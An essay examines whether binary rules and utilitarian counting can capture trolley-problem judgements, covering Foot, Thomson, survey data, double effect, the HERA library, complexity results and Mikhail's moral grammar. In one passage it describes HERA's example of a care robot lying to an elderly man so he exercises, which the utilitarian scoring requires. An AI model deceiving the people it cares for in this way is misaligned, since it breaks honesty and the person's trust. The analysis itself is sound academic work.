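# Can binary rules capture reasoning about whose lives to save? Formalising trolley judgements and its limits

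## Trolley cases, utilitarian counting and what a binary rule is

A trolley case is a hypothetical choice in which saving several people from a runaway vehicle causes the death of someone else. Philosophers have used such cases since the late 1960s to test moral principles. Psychologists present them to large numbers of people to study moral judgement, and researchers in machine ethics, who try to build programs that make acceptable moral choices, use them as test problems. The cases seem well suited to machines because the stories are short, the number of deaths is known in advance, and the verdict is a single word, usually "permissible" or "impermissible". It is harder to say whether discrete rules can capture the reasoning behind the verdicts, and the answer depends a good deal on what the rules are meant to achieve.

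### The driver, the switch and the footbridge

The first case comes from *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, by the British philosopher Philippa Foot (1967). She imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it enters. She compared the driver with a judge facing a mob that holds five hostages and demands a culprit for some crime. The judge does not know who did it, but he can save the five by framing and executing an innocent man. Both the driver and the judge can act so that one person dies instead of five. Foot expected people to say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, and she expected most of them to find the framing appalling. She thought the corruption of justice did not explain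 this, since a private person who killed an innocent man and passed him off as the criminal would horrify us too.

Foot drew the same contrast in medicine. Doctors are about to give one patient a massive dose of a scarce drug when five others arrive, each of whom could be saved by a fifth of that dose. She assumed that the five should have the drug. Nobody infers from this that doctors may kill someone and make a serum from his body, even if the serum would save several lives.

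Her own explanation distinguished negative duties, which are duties not to injure, from positive duties, which are duties to bring aid. Negative duties are generally stricter. The driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge could bring aid only by inflicting an injury, which he may not do.

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, found a case that this explanation does not fit. In her switch case, the driver has fainted, and a passer-by can divert the trolley from a track with five workmen to one with a single workman. Because the passer-by is not driving, he would only be letting the five die if he did nothing, but he would kill the one if he threw the switch. If killing one is worse than letting five die, he must leave the switch alone, yet Thomson thought that he may throw it. In her footbridge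 case, the agent can stop the trolley only by shoving a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Everybody she asked called this impermissible, and they said the same about a surgeon who could cut up one healthy visitor against his will and use his organs to save five patients.

In each of these cases, acting brings what Thomson called "a net saving of four lives", yet the verdicts differ. If anything explains the difference, it must be some fact other than the number of lives saved.

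Thomson's evidence came from the people she happened to ask. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) asked 70,000 visitors to a website what the man in each scene should do. Averaged over countries, 81% endorsed the sacrifice in the switch case and 51% in the footbridge case. Support was lower in the footbridge case than in the switch case in all 42 countries. The loop case, where the side track curves back and the one man's body stops the trolley, fell between them at 72%. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* mentions a similar study of 45 countries with broadly the same results.

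These figures suggest that people accept the sacrifice more readily at the switch than on the bridge. They give less support to the usual summary that most people judge the shove impermissible, since about half of this sample endorsed it. *Of trolleys and self-driving cars* (Königs, 2022) also gives that summary. The sample was self-selected, and the researchers estimate that a third of it consisted of young, college-educated men. The question was also what someone should do, which is slightly different from what is permissible.

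### Two principles

According to the utilitarian principle, an act is permissible only if no available alternative produces more total well-being. Applying the principle by counting lives requires assuming that each life holds about as much well-being as any other and that nothing else important is at stake. Given those assumptions, the principle permits both throwing the switch and performing the shove.

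The utilitarian principle also demands more than many people accept, even at the switch. Leaving the switch alone produces less well-being, so the principle forbids it. Thomson found that some people think morality requires turning the trolley, while others think only that one may turn it, and she sided with the latter. Asking only whether turning is permissible doesn't distinguish these views, because both groups would say yes. We also need to ask whether refraining is permissible. If turning is permissible and refraining is not, turning is a duty, and if both are permissible, turning is an option.

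The double effect principle separates the two cases by the role the death plays. Harm may be permissible as a foreseen side effect of a sufficiently good end, but not as the intended means to it. The idea goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives one traditional version, from the theologian Joseph Mangan, with four conditions that must all hold. The act must be good or indifferent in itself; the agent must intend the good effect and not the bad one; the bad effect must not be the means to the good one; and the reason for accepting the harm must be proportionately grave.

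Foot, who had once found the arguments for the principle conclusive, told a means from a side effect by asking whether the agent would still need the victim dead if he escaped. If the man on the narrow track saves himself by clinging to the tunnel wall, the driver does not jump down and kill him with a crowbar. The judge needs his victim dead, so if the man proves hard to hang, the judge must see to it that he dies some other way. The workman on Thomson's spur is like the man in the tunnel, because the five survive whether or not the trolley hits him. In the footbridge case, the trolley must hit the man for the five to survive.

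### Truth tables and what they prove

A Boolean variable is either true or false, such as "the person on the side track dies". A binary rule takes Boolean variables as input and returns a yes-or-no verdict. Mangan's four conditions, joined by "and", form a binary rule. A smaller example uses two variables, S for "fewer people die if the agent acts" and M for "a death is the means of rescue". This example ignores ties and uses S in place of the requirement of a sufficiently good end.

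| Example | S | M | Verdict by counting lives | Verdict by double effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch case | true | false | permissible | permissible |
| Footbridge case | true | true | permissible | impermissible |
| Diverting a trolley from one person onto five | false | false | impermissible | impermissible |
| Pushing five people off a bridge to save one | false | true | impermissible | impermissible |

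*Propositional Logic* (2023), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out a mechanical method for turning any such table into a formula. For each row with the verdict "permissible", we join all the variables with "and", putting "not" before those that are false in that row. We then join the resulting expressions with "or". The double effect column has one permissible row, so its formula is "S and not M". The counting column has two, so its formula is "(S and not M) or (S and M)", which simplifies to "S". If a column has no permissible row, its formula can be a contradiction such as "S and not S".

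The recipe works for any number of variables, so any finite table of yes-or-no verdicts over Boolean features (facts about the situation that may bear on the verdict) has a formula in "and", "or" and "not". A machine can also run such a formula, which Claude Shannon interpreted in 1940 as a description of a switching circuit.

The table must not contain two cases with the same inputs and different verdicts. If S is the only variable, the switch and footbridge cases have identical inputs, so no rule can permit one and forbid the other. Königs presents the trolley problem as a paradox with much the same structure. People judge it permissible to trade one life for several in one set of cases and impermissible in another, the two sets do not seem to differ in any morally relevant respect, and cases that do not differ in such a respect should get the same verdict. At least one of these claims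 has to be rejected. A programmer can resolve the conflict by adding a variable such as M. The variable "the agent is standing on a bridge" would separate the two cases just as well, though hardly anyone would accept it as a moral reason.

Encoding a list of verdicts as a binary rule proves little, because every possible table of verdicts has a formula, even one based on hair colour. With n binary variables, a table has 2ⁿ rows, and there are 2 to the power of 2ⁿ possible tables: 16 for two variables, 256 for three and more than four billion for five. Ten variables already make 1,024 rows, and somebody must either fill in each one or trust a shorter rule to do it. The questions worth arguing about are whether a short rule covers new cases, whether anyone can list the relevant features in advance, and whether the verdicts are right.

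The early literature gives some reason for caution about new cases, because nearly every one made the rule longer. A ban on killing one to avoid letting five die fits the judge and the surgeon but not the switch case. A ban on using a death as a means fits the switch case, but it does not cover a case of Foot's in which a hospital could save five patients by manufacturing a gas whose lethal fumes would drift into the room of a sixth. That death is only a side effect, yet Foot still thought the act wrong. Thomson proposed that the agent may make an existing threat fall on fewer people, provided that the means do not themselves infringe a right of the person it falls on. This permits turning a trolley but not shoving a man, which infringes his rights. To rule out wobbling the handrail he is leaning on, she counted among the "means" everything the agent must bring about for the threat to shift,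 including the man's fall. Others told her that the passer-by may borrow the one workman's nail file without asking if he needs it to work the switch. If that is acceptable, then only sufficiently stringent rights can count.

Thomson had anticipated something like this. *Thomson's Other Method of Trolley Cases* quotes her 1976 warning that we should not apply the contrast between killing and letting die in a "simple, mechanical way" and have to look at each case by itself.

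Listing the features in advance is no easier. Thomson held that one may turn the trolley "other things being equal", and she gave an example where they are not: the five are gangsters dressed as workmen, who tied the sixth man to the spur hoping that someone would turn the trolley onto him. In another variant, the surgeon's five patients are dying because he poisoned them. Thomson thought he still may not operate, although he will have killed five if he does not and will kill one if he does, which seems like the tram driver's choice. So it matters whether the agent has yet to do any of the killing or has already done part of it, and few people would have thought to list that feature before they met the case. Particularists, who deny that moral verdicts depend on general principles, do not expect the list ever to be complete.

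The formula "S and not M" gives opposite verdicts depending on whether M is true, but it does not settle whether M is true. Foot retold a story that shows how hard this can be to decide. A party of cavers is trapped by rising water behind a fat man stuck in the cave mouth, and they have a stick of dynamite. They might claim that they intend only to blast him out of the way and merely foresee his death. Foot found this claim ridiculous, but she admitted that defenders of double effect would have considerable difficulty saying where to draw the line.

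The verdicts themselves are disputed. In 2008 Thomson reversed her own view and argued that the passer-by should not turn the trolley (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In part of a lecture, Kamm (2024) discusses how the distinction between killing and letting die might then eliminate the problem as Thomson had come to see it. Königs reports that Joshua Greene instead wants to dismiss the intuition against the shove. A rule with a clause to distinguish the two cases may therefore reproduce a mistaken verdict. Either correction would make the rule easier to write, because a ban on killing one to save five fits both cases if turning the trolley is impermissible, and counting lives fits both if the shove is permissible.

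### Three aims of a formalisation

A formalisation restates a judgement or principle in a language exact enough for a machine to apply it. People who attempt one may have quite different aims.

Someone formalising trolley judgements may want to compute what utilitarianism implies. Their program then succeeds if its verdicts follow from the utilitarian principle, the facts and some measure of well-being. The program is not in error if it classifies pushing the man off the footbridge as permissible and half the public disagrees.

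A binary rule may be meant to reproduce what most people judge, in which case the survey by Awad and colleagues is the test. They report that, on average, 81% of people answered "yes" at the switch and 51% on the footbridge. Rounding these averages to a majority verdict gives "yes" in both cases, which removes the difference that made the cases interesting. A model that returned proportions would keep it.

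Or they may want the program to return what ought to be done, which no survey can settle. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, objects that researchers who score algorithms against survey answers to trolley-style cases are using the survey "as a proxy for moral facts", when the score measures how close a program comes to average opinion. Königs similarly argues that finding the principle behind people's verdicts solves a descriptive problem, and that philosophers must still show that the principle is plausible in its own right and not a morally arbitrary fact about human psychology.

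Views differ widely on how much of this reasoning rules can capture. On one view, counting lives is simple arithmetic that a few lines of code can do. Others believe that ordinary trolley judgements follow rules that people apply but cannot state, and some programmers have written the double effect principle into software that returns verdicts on trolley cases. Proponents of a rival view attribute people's verdicts to learned weights and prefer a weighted model, which gives each feature a number and combines the numbers into a score or a probability. Particularists doubt that any finite set of rules settles every case. Others object to the counting itself because they think people are not interchangeable. For example, one person on the track may be the agent's child, to whom the agent has a special obligation (a duty owed to a particular person because of a relationship, role or promise).

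## The view that counting lives is a simple calculation

If every life counts the same, a utilitarian facing a trolley case only has to find the option with fewer deaths. The method also works well for new cases. A utilitarian treats Foot's hospital gas and Thomson's passer-by at the switch alike, because in both cases five deaths are worse than one. People who reject utilitarianism mostly object to its verdicts or, like the philosopher John Taurek, to adding up lives at all, and few of them would say the arithmetic is difficult.

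### From Bentham's sum to a program

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham described a procedure for moral arithmetic in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He starts with one person whom an act would affect and estimates the value of each pleasure and pain it would give them, according to how intense, long-lasting, certain and soon it is, allowing for the further pleasures and pains likely to follow. He subtracts the total pain from the total pleasure, does the same for everyone else affected, and adds the balances together. If the result is positive, the act tends to do good on the whole. Applying the utilitarian principle also requires comparing this result with those of the alternatives.

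Bentham's procedure is hard to carry out in ordinary life because there is no agreed unit for the intensity of a pain. A trolley case avoids this problem by making everything equal except the number of people.

*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes HERA, short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", a software library for robots that carries out the comparison mechanically. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel don't advocate utilitarianism. HERA also contains other principles, including a version of double effect, and they want a robot to be able to hesitate or ask a human when the principles conflict. Still, the utilitarian part of the library is a very clear statement of the counting view.

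A HERA model has Boolean variables for the agent's possible actions and their consequences. Each option makes exactly one action true. Each consequence has a structural equation, a formula in "and", "or" and "not" that determines when the consequence is true. A consequence can depend on the action and on other consequences but not on itself, even indirectly, so the program can work out every consequence from the chosen action. The modeller also gives the actions and consequences integer utilities, positive for good and negative for bad, and records the agent's intentions, which the utilitarian principle ignores.

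For the switch case, let a₁ be throwing the switch and a₂ refraining. Let c₁ be "the one person dies" and c₂ "the five people die". The structural equations are:

c₁ := a₁

c₂ := not a₁

The utilities reflect the number of people. The death of the one counts −1 and his survival +1, while the death of the five counts −5 and their survival +5. If U(w) is the sum of the utilities of all the consequences and non-consequences under option w, the utilitarian principle becomes:

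w is permissible if and only if U(w) ≥ U(v) for every available option v.

| Option | One person dies (c₁) | Five people die (c₂) | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the switch | true | false | −1 + 5 = 4 |
| Refrain | false | true | 1 − 5 = −4 |

Throwing the switch is therefore permissible and refraining is not, so throwing it is a duty. Counting survivals as well as deaths widens the gap between the options from 4 to 8 but doesn't change their ranking.

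The equations matter more in another example, in which a boat with four people aboard is too heavy and will sink unless the crew throws the biggest person into the sea. That person dies either way, so the equation for the death must be "the crew throws the person overboard or the boat sinks". Throwing scores −1 + 3 = 2, and refraining scores −1 − 3 = −4. A modeller who copied the pattern of the trolley equations would wrongly record that the biggest person survives if the crew does nothing. The arithmetic is trivial in both examples, but the program relies on a human to describe the situation correctly.

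### Where the integers come from

Every variable in these models is binary, but the verdict depends on the integer utilities. Another principle in HERA, the Pareto principle, shows this because it uses only the sign of each utility, not its size. It forbids an option only if some alternative is better in at least one respect and worse in none. In the switch case it permits both throwing and refraining, because each choice leads to the death of somebody who would have lived under the other. To derive a duty to throw the switch, the program must also use the fact that 5 is larger than 1. Lindner and colleagues cite a psychological study in which the utilitarian and Pareto principles disagreed in exactly the cases that people rated as morally difficult. If that holds up, people find a dilemma hard when the answer depends on weighing one person's loss against another's gain.

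Changing the size of the utilities can reverse the verdict. Suppose the modeller gives the one person's life a utility of 6 and keeps the equations the same. Throwing the switch scores −6 + 5 = −1 and refraining scores 6 − 5 = 1, so the agent must let the five die. If the one person's life has a utility of 5, the options tie and the principle permits both.

In the previous section, somebody had to compare the numbers of deaths before the variable S, "fewer people die if the agent acts", could be true or false. The rule itself can include this comparison, because computers store integers as bits and add and compare them with circuits built from "and", "or" and "not". For integers up to a fixed size, the whole utilitarian calculation is one large binary rule, although somebody still has to supply the integers.

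Using integers as utilities seems harmless when they are head counts, but less so in HERA's example of a care robot. The robot falsely tells an elderly man, Mr Smith, that it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. The lie works, and he becomes healthy. Lindner and colleagues give his false belief a utility of −1, good health +5 and poor health −5. Lying then scores 4 and honesty −5, so the utilitarian principle requires the lie. If they had set the false belief below −10, the principle would have forbidden the lie. They assume the numbers for the sake of the example, and it is hard to see what measurement could have settled them.

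A robot might learn the utilities instead. Lindner and colleagues describe a robot that can bake a cake or kill three people and does not know whether cakes or deaths are good or bad. It starts with four models, one for each combination, each with a probability of 0.25. It then sees someone praise a cake and, later, someone condemn a death. In their model, praise is more likely for good things than for bad ones (0.8 against 0.2), and the reverse holds for condemnation. The robot uses Bayes' rule, which revises probabilities in light of evidence, and its confidence that the utilitarian principle permits baking the cake rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The praise alone leaves this figure at 0.5, because baking a good cake is still impermissible if killing people is better.

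This reduces the modeller's work, but the robot learns only whether cakes and deaths are good or bad. The modeller still has to build in the sizes, 1 for a cake and 3 for three deaths, and the assumption that human praise indicates what is good.

### Adding probability

In trolley stories, the five will usually die for certain unless someone throws the switch. Suppose instead that throwing the switch certainly kills one person, while refraining kills five with probability p and otherwise kills nobody. The expected number of deaths, which is the average over many repetitions, is 1 for throwing and 5p for refraining. Throwing therefore minimises expected deaths when 5p > 1, or p > 0.2. More generally, if n people on the main track would die with probability p and m people on the side track with probability q, the agent should throw the switch when np > mq.

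Many people may find that threshold low. At p = 0.3 the agent should throw the switch, although in seven cases out of ten he will have killed someone when nobody would have died otherwise. A more cautious rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. But the worst outcome of throwing the switch is one death and the worst outcome of refraining is five, so under this rule the agent should throw it even when p is 0.01. Someone has to choose between these rules before the calculation starts. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, compares two such rules in another example and notes that they take about the same computing time but make a significant moral difference.

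### What happens when the problem grows

Stenseke mainly asks what happens to calculations like these in larger problems. Computational complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. By convention, a problem is tractable if some algorithm can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. It is intractable if every algorithm needs more steps than that, such as a number that doubles with each additional item. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can give the correct answer for every input, however much time it has.

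Stenseke begins with an agent who has an oracle, an imaginary device that instantly gives the value of any action's outcome, so the agent only has to find the best action. By his count, going through n actions takes 3 + 5n steps, or 13 for a choice between two.

Combinations of actions are harder to evaluate because the value of doing two things together may differ from the sum of their separate values, so the agent has to query the oracle about each combination. With n actions there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations. Four actions give 15, or 64 if the order matters, and thirty give more than a billion. A computer that checked a billion combinations per second would need about 13 days for fifty actions and more than 36 years for sixty.

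Without the oracle, the agent also has to predict what its actions will cause. Stenseke illustrates this with a trolley case drawn as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each variable depends on the variables that feed into it. His network has eight true-or-false variables, including whether it is a public holiday, whether it is raining, whether the train operators are stressed and whether someone pulls the lever. A computer can list all 256 combinations of their values almost instantly. But for Bayesian networks in general, calculating probabilities is NP-hard, whether exactly or approximately. No method can do it efficiently for every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false but nobody has disproved.

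Finding the best policy is undecidable for an agent that acts step by step, sees only part of its surroundings and plans over an unlimited future. If the problem has a fixed end, an algorithm can solve it, though in general not in a practical amount of time.

Stenseke concludes from results of this kind that perfect moral machines are impossible, whether they are utilitarian, duty-based or virtue-based.

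### Judging a whole plan

Two of HERA's designers had already met a similar difficulty. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel consider how to judge a sequence of actions. A utilitarian can't judge each action separately, because the best plan may include a step that makes things worse for a while. They therefore apply the utilitarian principle to the plan's final state, so a plan is permissible if and only if no reachable state has a higher utility than that one.

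In their version of the switch case, the lever initially sends the tram towards the five. The agent's only action is to pull it, and the tram moves by itself at times 1 and 2. Pulling the lever before the tram moves leads to one death, and doing nothing (the empty plan) leads to five. These outcomes score 4 and −4 as before, so pulling is permissible and doing nothing is not.

The check is quick here because there are only two outcomes to compare. But twenty Boolean variables can describe more than a million states, and approving a plan means ruling out every sequence of actions that might lead to a better outcome. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel prove that this problem is "PSPACE-complete". PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class,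 and nobody knows an efficient method for solving any of them.

Their proof turns any planning puzzle into a moral question. It adds two actions to the puzzle. The first earns one point immediately, and the second earns another point but is available only after the agent has solved the puzzle. Taking the first point and stopping is permissible if the puzzle has no solution, because one point is then the best the agent can do, and impermissible if it has one, because the agent could have earned two. A program that could always judge such plans could therefore also tell whether any given planning puzzle has a solution, which is already as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

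Checking that a plan contains no intrinsically bad action is much easier, since the program can look through the list for a negative number. But researchers have to assign those numbers first. In their footbridge model, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel assume that pushing is bad in itself and give it −1. This matters for the claim that duties take less computation to evaluate than consequences. Stenseke and Balkenius (2022), in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, point out that an earlier analysis found both kinds of evaluation to need exponential time in the worst case, which conflicts with the result about plans. One likely reason for the conflict is that the computing time depends heavily on how many of the moral judgements the researchers make in advance, when they write down the problem.

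### The halting problem

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program and every input, whether that program will stop or run for ever. Predicting this is called the halting problem, and some people take Turing's proof to show that machines cannot be moral.

In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) imagines a military drone that has inferred three commitments from data about human behaviour: to destroy military targets, minimise collateral damage and respect international law. After the drone decides to strike an airbase, civilians gather next to the base, and the drone must reconsider. If its calculation never finishes, the earlier decision stands, and the drone bombs the base without having decided anything about the civilians. We might want a machine that could check in advance whether the drone will reach a decision, but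 Passamonti argues that Turing's theorem rules out such a machine. Nobody can then guarantee that the drone will always decide, and he thinks an agent without that guarantee is not a moral agent. He limits the argument to machines that learn their principles from data, and he accepts that the drone may be able to compute many of its decisions.

I would expect a computer scientist to object that this asks too much of the theorem.

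Turing proved that no single method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop, but proving that a particular program stops is often easy. HERA's utilitarian check goes through a finite list of options and works out a finite number of consequences for each, so it always stops. A learned system can also be certain to stop, even if nobody understands its principles. For instance, a neural network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed number of operations on each input.

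An engineer could also have the drone abort the strike when a time limit runs out, since the danger in Passamonti's example comes largely from a default that kills people. A time limit doesn't guarantee a good answer, but neither does a human operator. Passamonti assumes that a human would always reach a new decision, which seems optimistic about people under pressure.

### How much the complexity results rule out

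Stenseke's conclusion is better supported because it draws on proofs about well-defined problems, but it is easy to read too much into it. A perfect moral machine, in his sense, would have to find the best answer to every problem of a given type, including the largest and most awkward ones. The intractability proofs concern the worst case as the input grows. They show, usually on the assumption that P ≠ NP or something similar, that some problems would take far too long to solve. Only the undecidability results show that no machine could ever solve certain problems, and the one about policies applies only if the future is unlimited.

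None of this applies to a choice between two options whose outcomes are already given. Stenseke says that intractability is no major concern if the input is certain to stay small. A trolley case is a very small problem, so the counting view is still defensible there. It is much harder to defend as an account of how a machine should run a hospital or plan an evacuation, where no one starts with a complete list of the options and the number of deaths each would lead to.

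Stenseke argues that many of the problems remain intractable even for approximate solutions, which aim for a good answer instead of the best one. Where approximation does work, someone must still decide how far from the best is acceptable. He advises developers to aim for the "best possible" with the resources they have. He also describes conditions that make prediction tractable, such as a network in which the variables form a simple chain, but a network simple enough to compute may leave out a cause that matters.

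Stenseke and Balkenius used a simulation to test some methods that need less computation. They created ten situations with several possible actions each and gave the actions random values between −40 and +40. The programs did not have these values at the start. One program tried every action and then compared all the recorded values before each later choice. Another took the first action it found with a positive value, which was much faster but produced worse results. A third found the best action and stored it as a rule of the form "in this situation, do that". Over 300 decisions, it reached the same optimal values as the exhaustive program with one-twentieth of the computation.

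The saving is impressive, but the conditions favoured stored rules. The same ten situations recurred unchanged, and the program could try every action to see what happened. Stenseke and Balkenius say that such exploration suits situations where no action has a devastating consequence, so it can't be used to learn about the footbridge case.

A more general reply comes from Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*. They treat moral reasoning as a problem of spending a limited budget. An agent can spend it on breadth, by representing more people and more of the interactions between them, or on depth, by following the consequences further into the future. If b is the breadth, H the number of future steps and B the budget, their simplest model requires:

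αb + βbHᵖ ≤ B

Here α and β are positive constants and p is at least 1. The first term measures the resources needed to represent the situation, and the second measures those needed to simulate it. When p is 1 and representation needs few resources, doubling the breadth roughly halves the number of steps the agent can look ahead. On this account, act utilitarianism, which applies the utilitarian principle to individual acts, is a strategy of devoting most resources to breadth and adding up people's welfare.

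Kanwal and colleagues measure the value lost through these shortcuts as regret, the difference between what an agent achieves and what an agent with unlimited resources would have achieved. In their worked example, a moderator of an online network can sanction two extremists, or can also sanction a person who connects them to moderate users. When the moderator looks two steps ahead, the wider sanction seems better, scoring −0.088 against −0.297. When the moderator looks ten steps ahead, it scores worse, −0.715 against −0.581, because the resentment it causes has had time to build up. The narrower sanction is also better over an unlimited future, so the short-sighted choice has a regret of about 0.32.

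Too little breadth can be just as harmful. If the moderator's model groups the extremists and the connector together, it must treat them all alike, which leaves out the better option. HERA's trolley model similarly represents five people with the single variable c₂. That works as long as they live or die together, but the model could not describe a switch that saved three of them.

This is a theoretical framework with a small constructed example, and its authors call their sketches of ethical theories caricatures. They also assume that the welfare function and the workings of the world are already known, which leaves out much of what makes real decisions hard. The framework does clearly answer the claim that a machine must be perfect or fail, because two imperfect methods with the same budget can have very different amounts of regret. However, nobody can calculate the regret exactly outside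 small examples, because that requires the unlimited agent's answer.

### A standard of rightness or a decision procedure

A standard of rightness states what makes an act right, while a decision procedure is a method for choosing what to do. The utilitarian principle is a standard, so it applies even if nobody could have worked out the best option in time. If the calculation would take a computer thousands of years, that is an excellent reason not to use the principle as a decision procedure, but it doesn't show that the standard is wrong.

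Bentham wanted people to keep his procedure in view, but he did not expect them to go through all of it before every moral judgement. He thought their judgements would become more exact the more closely they followed it. Later utilitarians can go further and advise against calculating at all in some situations. Someone who stops to count lives may be short of time, badly informed or biased in their own favour, and may do more good by following a simple rule. The program that stored its best actions as rules worked on the same principle. Regret also fits the distinction, since it compares imperfect procedures against the standard.

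Stenseke asks what the point of moral theorising is if it cannot inform practical decisions. A utilitarian can answer that the standard informs decisions indirectly, by helping us choose which rules to follow. Choosing the rules still requires predicting what happens when people follow them, but we can make those predictions in advance and correct them later, which is impossible when a trolley is already on its way.

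The distinction helps less when a programmer wants to use utilitarianism only to test a finished machine. The proof by Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel is about checking an existing plan, so even the test may be intractable for long plans. In the switch case, the programmer can run the test in 13 steps, provided that someone has supplied the outcomes and decided what each life is worth.

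## The view that ordinary trolley judgements follow unstated rules

Counting lives gives the same answer at the switch and on the footbridge, so it can't explain why people judge the two cases differently. Perhaps they follow other rules that they can't state. Similarly, most English speakers notice immediately that "the dog chased the cat" is a sentence and "dog chased cat the the" is not, but few could write down the grammar they are using.

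The American law professor John Mikhail has developed this comparison in detail. In *Universal moral grammar* (2007), he proposes that people have tacit knowledge of moral rules and that some of this knowledge is innate. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008), in *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*, trace the idea to the political philosopher John Rawls and the linguist Noam Chomsky, who argued that children are born with the foundations of grammar.

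Martin (2012), a critic of the idea of a moral grammar, sets out its supporters' two main arguments in *Against the Linguistic Analogy*. The first is that people can judge any number of new cases after seeing only a limited number of actions, so they must have rules that generate the verdicts. The second is that children acquire a moral sense quickly and easily, which suggests that part of it is inborn. Only the first argument matters for writing the rules down, since a learned rule would serve as well as an innate one. Cushman and Young (2011) suggest that many of the patterns in moral judgement come from the ordinary mental processes people use to decide what caused an event and what somebody intended. If so, the patterns could be real even if nobody has a special moral faculty.

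### From the story to an act tree

The footbridge story doesn't mention means, side effects or legal wrongs, so the mind has to add them before it can apply any rule about them. *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions* (Demont, 2013) summarises the account of this process in Mikhail's book *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011). On this account, the mind first finds the relevant descriptions of what the agent does, such as "throwing the switch", "turning the trolley" and "killing the man". It puts these events in chronological order and works out which caused which. It then labels their effects as good or bad, counting a death as bad and a rescue from death as good.

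The next step adds intentions. The mind gives the agent the benefit of the doubt by treating the good effect as the goal and the bad effects as side effects. However, anything the agent must bring about to reach the goal counts as a means, even if it is bad. The last step identifies which events are legal wrongs. The two that matter here are homicide and battery, which is touching someone without their "express, implied or hypothetical consent". Making a trolley hit someone also counts as battery.

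The result is an act tree, a diagram whose trunk runs from the agent's bodily movement up through the means to the goal, with side effects as branches. In *Machine Learning and Human Cognition*, Mikhail (2017) draws the trees for both cases and gives each event a time relative to the moment the agent acts. The stages are as follows.

| Stage | Switch case | Footbridge case |
|---|---|---|
| Order in time | The agent throws the switch. The trolley turns, and the five are safe. It then hits the one man, who dies. | The agent touches the man and throws him. The trolley hits him. The five are then safe, and he dies. |
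| Causes | Turning the trolley saves the five and also leads to the collision. | The collision saves the five and also kills the man. |
| Good and bad effects | The rescue is good. The collision and the death are bad. | The rescue is good. The collision and the death are bad. |
| Intentions | The rescue is the goal. Throwing the switch and turning the trolley are means. The collision and the death are side effects. | The rescue is the goal. Touching the man, throwing him and the collision are means. The death is a side effect. |
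| Legal wrongs | One battery and one homicide, both side effects | Three batteries, all means, and one homicide, a side effect |

The man's death is a side effect in both trees. On the footbridge, stopping the trolley requires the man's body but not his death. On Mikhail's analysis, the earlier truth table's variable M, "a death is the means of rescue", is false in both cases. A rule that used M would permit the shove, for the same reason that Foot's cavers gave when they claimed to foresee the fat man's death without intending it. Mikhail avoids this problem by asking whether the battery is a means, since an agent who pushes someone in front of a trolley can hardly claim that the collision was not part of the plan. So M should be replaced with a variable B, "a battery is a means of rescue", which is false at the switch and true on the footbridge.

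### The two rules

Mikhail argues that tacit knowledge of two legal rules explains an indefinitely large number of trolley verdicts. One rule prohibits intentional battery. The other, a version of the double effect principle, sets conditions under which an act that would normally be a battery or a homicide may be permissible. The agent must intend only the good effects and must not intend the wrong itself as a goal or a means. The good effects must outweigh the bad ones, and there must be no morally better alternative. Any act that the rules do not forbid is permissible, and an act is obligatory if they forbid leaving it undone.

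At the switch, the agent knowingly causes a battery and a homicide, so throwing the switch needs an excuse. Double effect provides one and makes the act permissible, because both wrongs are side effects, five lives outweigh one, and the only alternative is to let the five die. On the footbridge, the three batteries are means, so double effect does not excuse pushing the man, and pushing him is impermissible. Since all four conditions must hold, the rules would forbid pushing him no matter how many people it would save.

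Mikhail's book tests these rules on twelve cases, several of which isolate one condition. In one, a man saves another man's life by throwing him out of the trolley's path. He has no time to ask, but anyone would agree to being thrown clear, so the act is not battery. In others, turning the trolley would kill someone to save expensive equipment, or the agent could have sent it down an empty track. In another, the agent doesn't care about the five and throws the switch because he wants to kill the man on the side track.

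Demont objects that if people presume good intentions by instinct, anyone who sets out to do evil must have defective instincts and would need treatment rather than punishment. But the presumption concerns how observers interpret an act, and they can drop it when the story describes a motive like the one in the last case.

### The evidence from websites

In an early experiment, Mikhail and his colleagues tested the switch and footbridge cases on 40 participants and found a difference in their verdicts far too large to be due to chance. One participant commented, "I don't know why I chose differently in the second scenario."

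Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, put the same question to about 5,000 website visitors. They compared only the first case each person saw, so that one answer could not influence the next. In their version of the switch case, a passenger can turn a runaway train, and 89% judged this permissible, while 11% judged the shove permissible. The difference appeared in all 36 groups they tested, defined by age, sex, religion, education, ethnicity, nationality and exposure to moral philosophy. However, about 84% of the people in this comparison were from the United States, and the Indian group had 24 members.

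The 11% is hard to reconcile with the 51% who endorsed the shove in the survey by Awad and colleagues. That survey asked what the man should do, but this doesn't explain the gap, because people who think he should push presumably also think that he may. The samples differed in date, language and nationality, and any of these might be responsible. A programmer who wants to reproduce "what most people judge" would find a clear majority in one survey and a nearly even split in the other.

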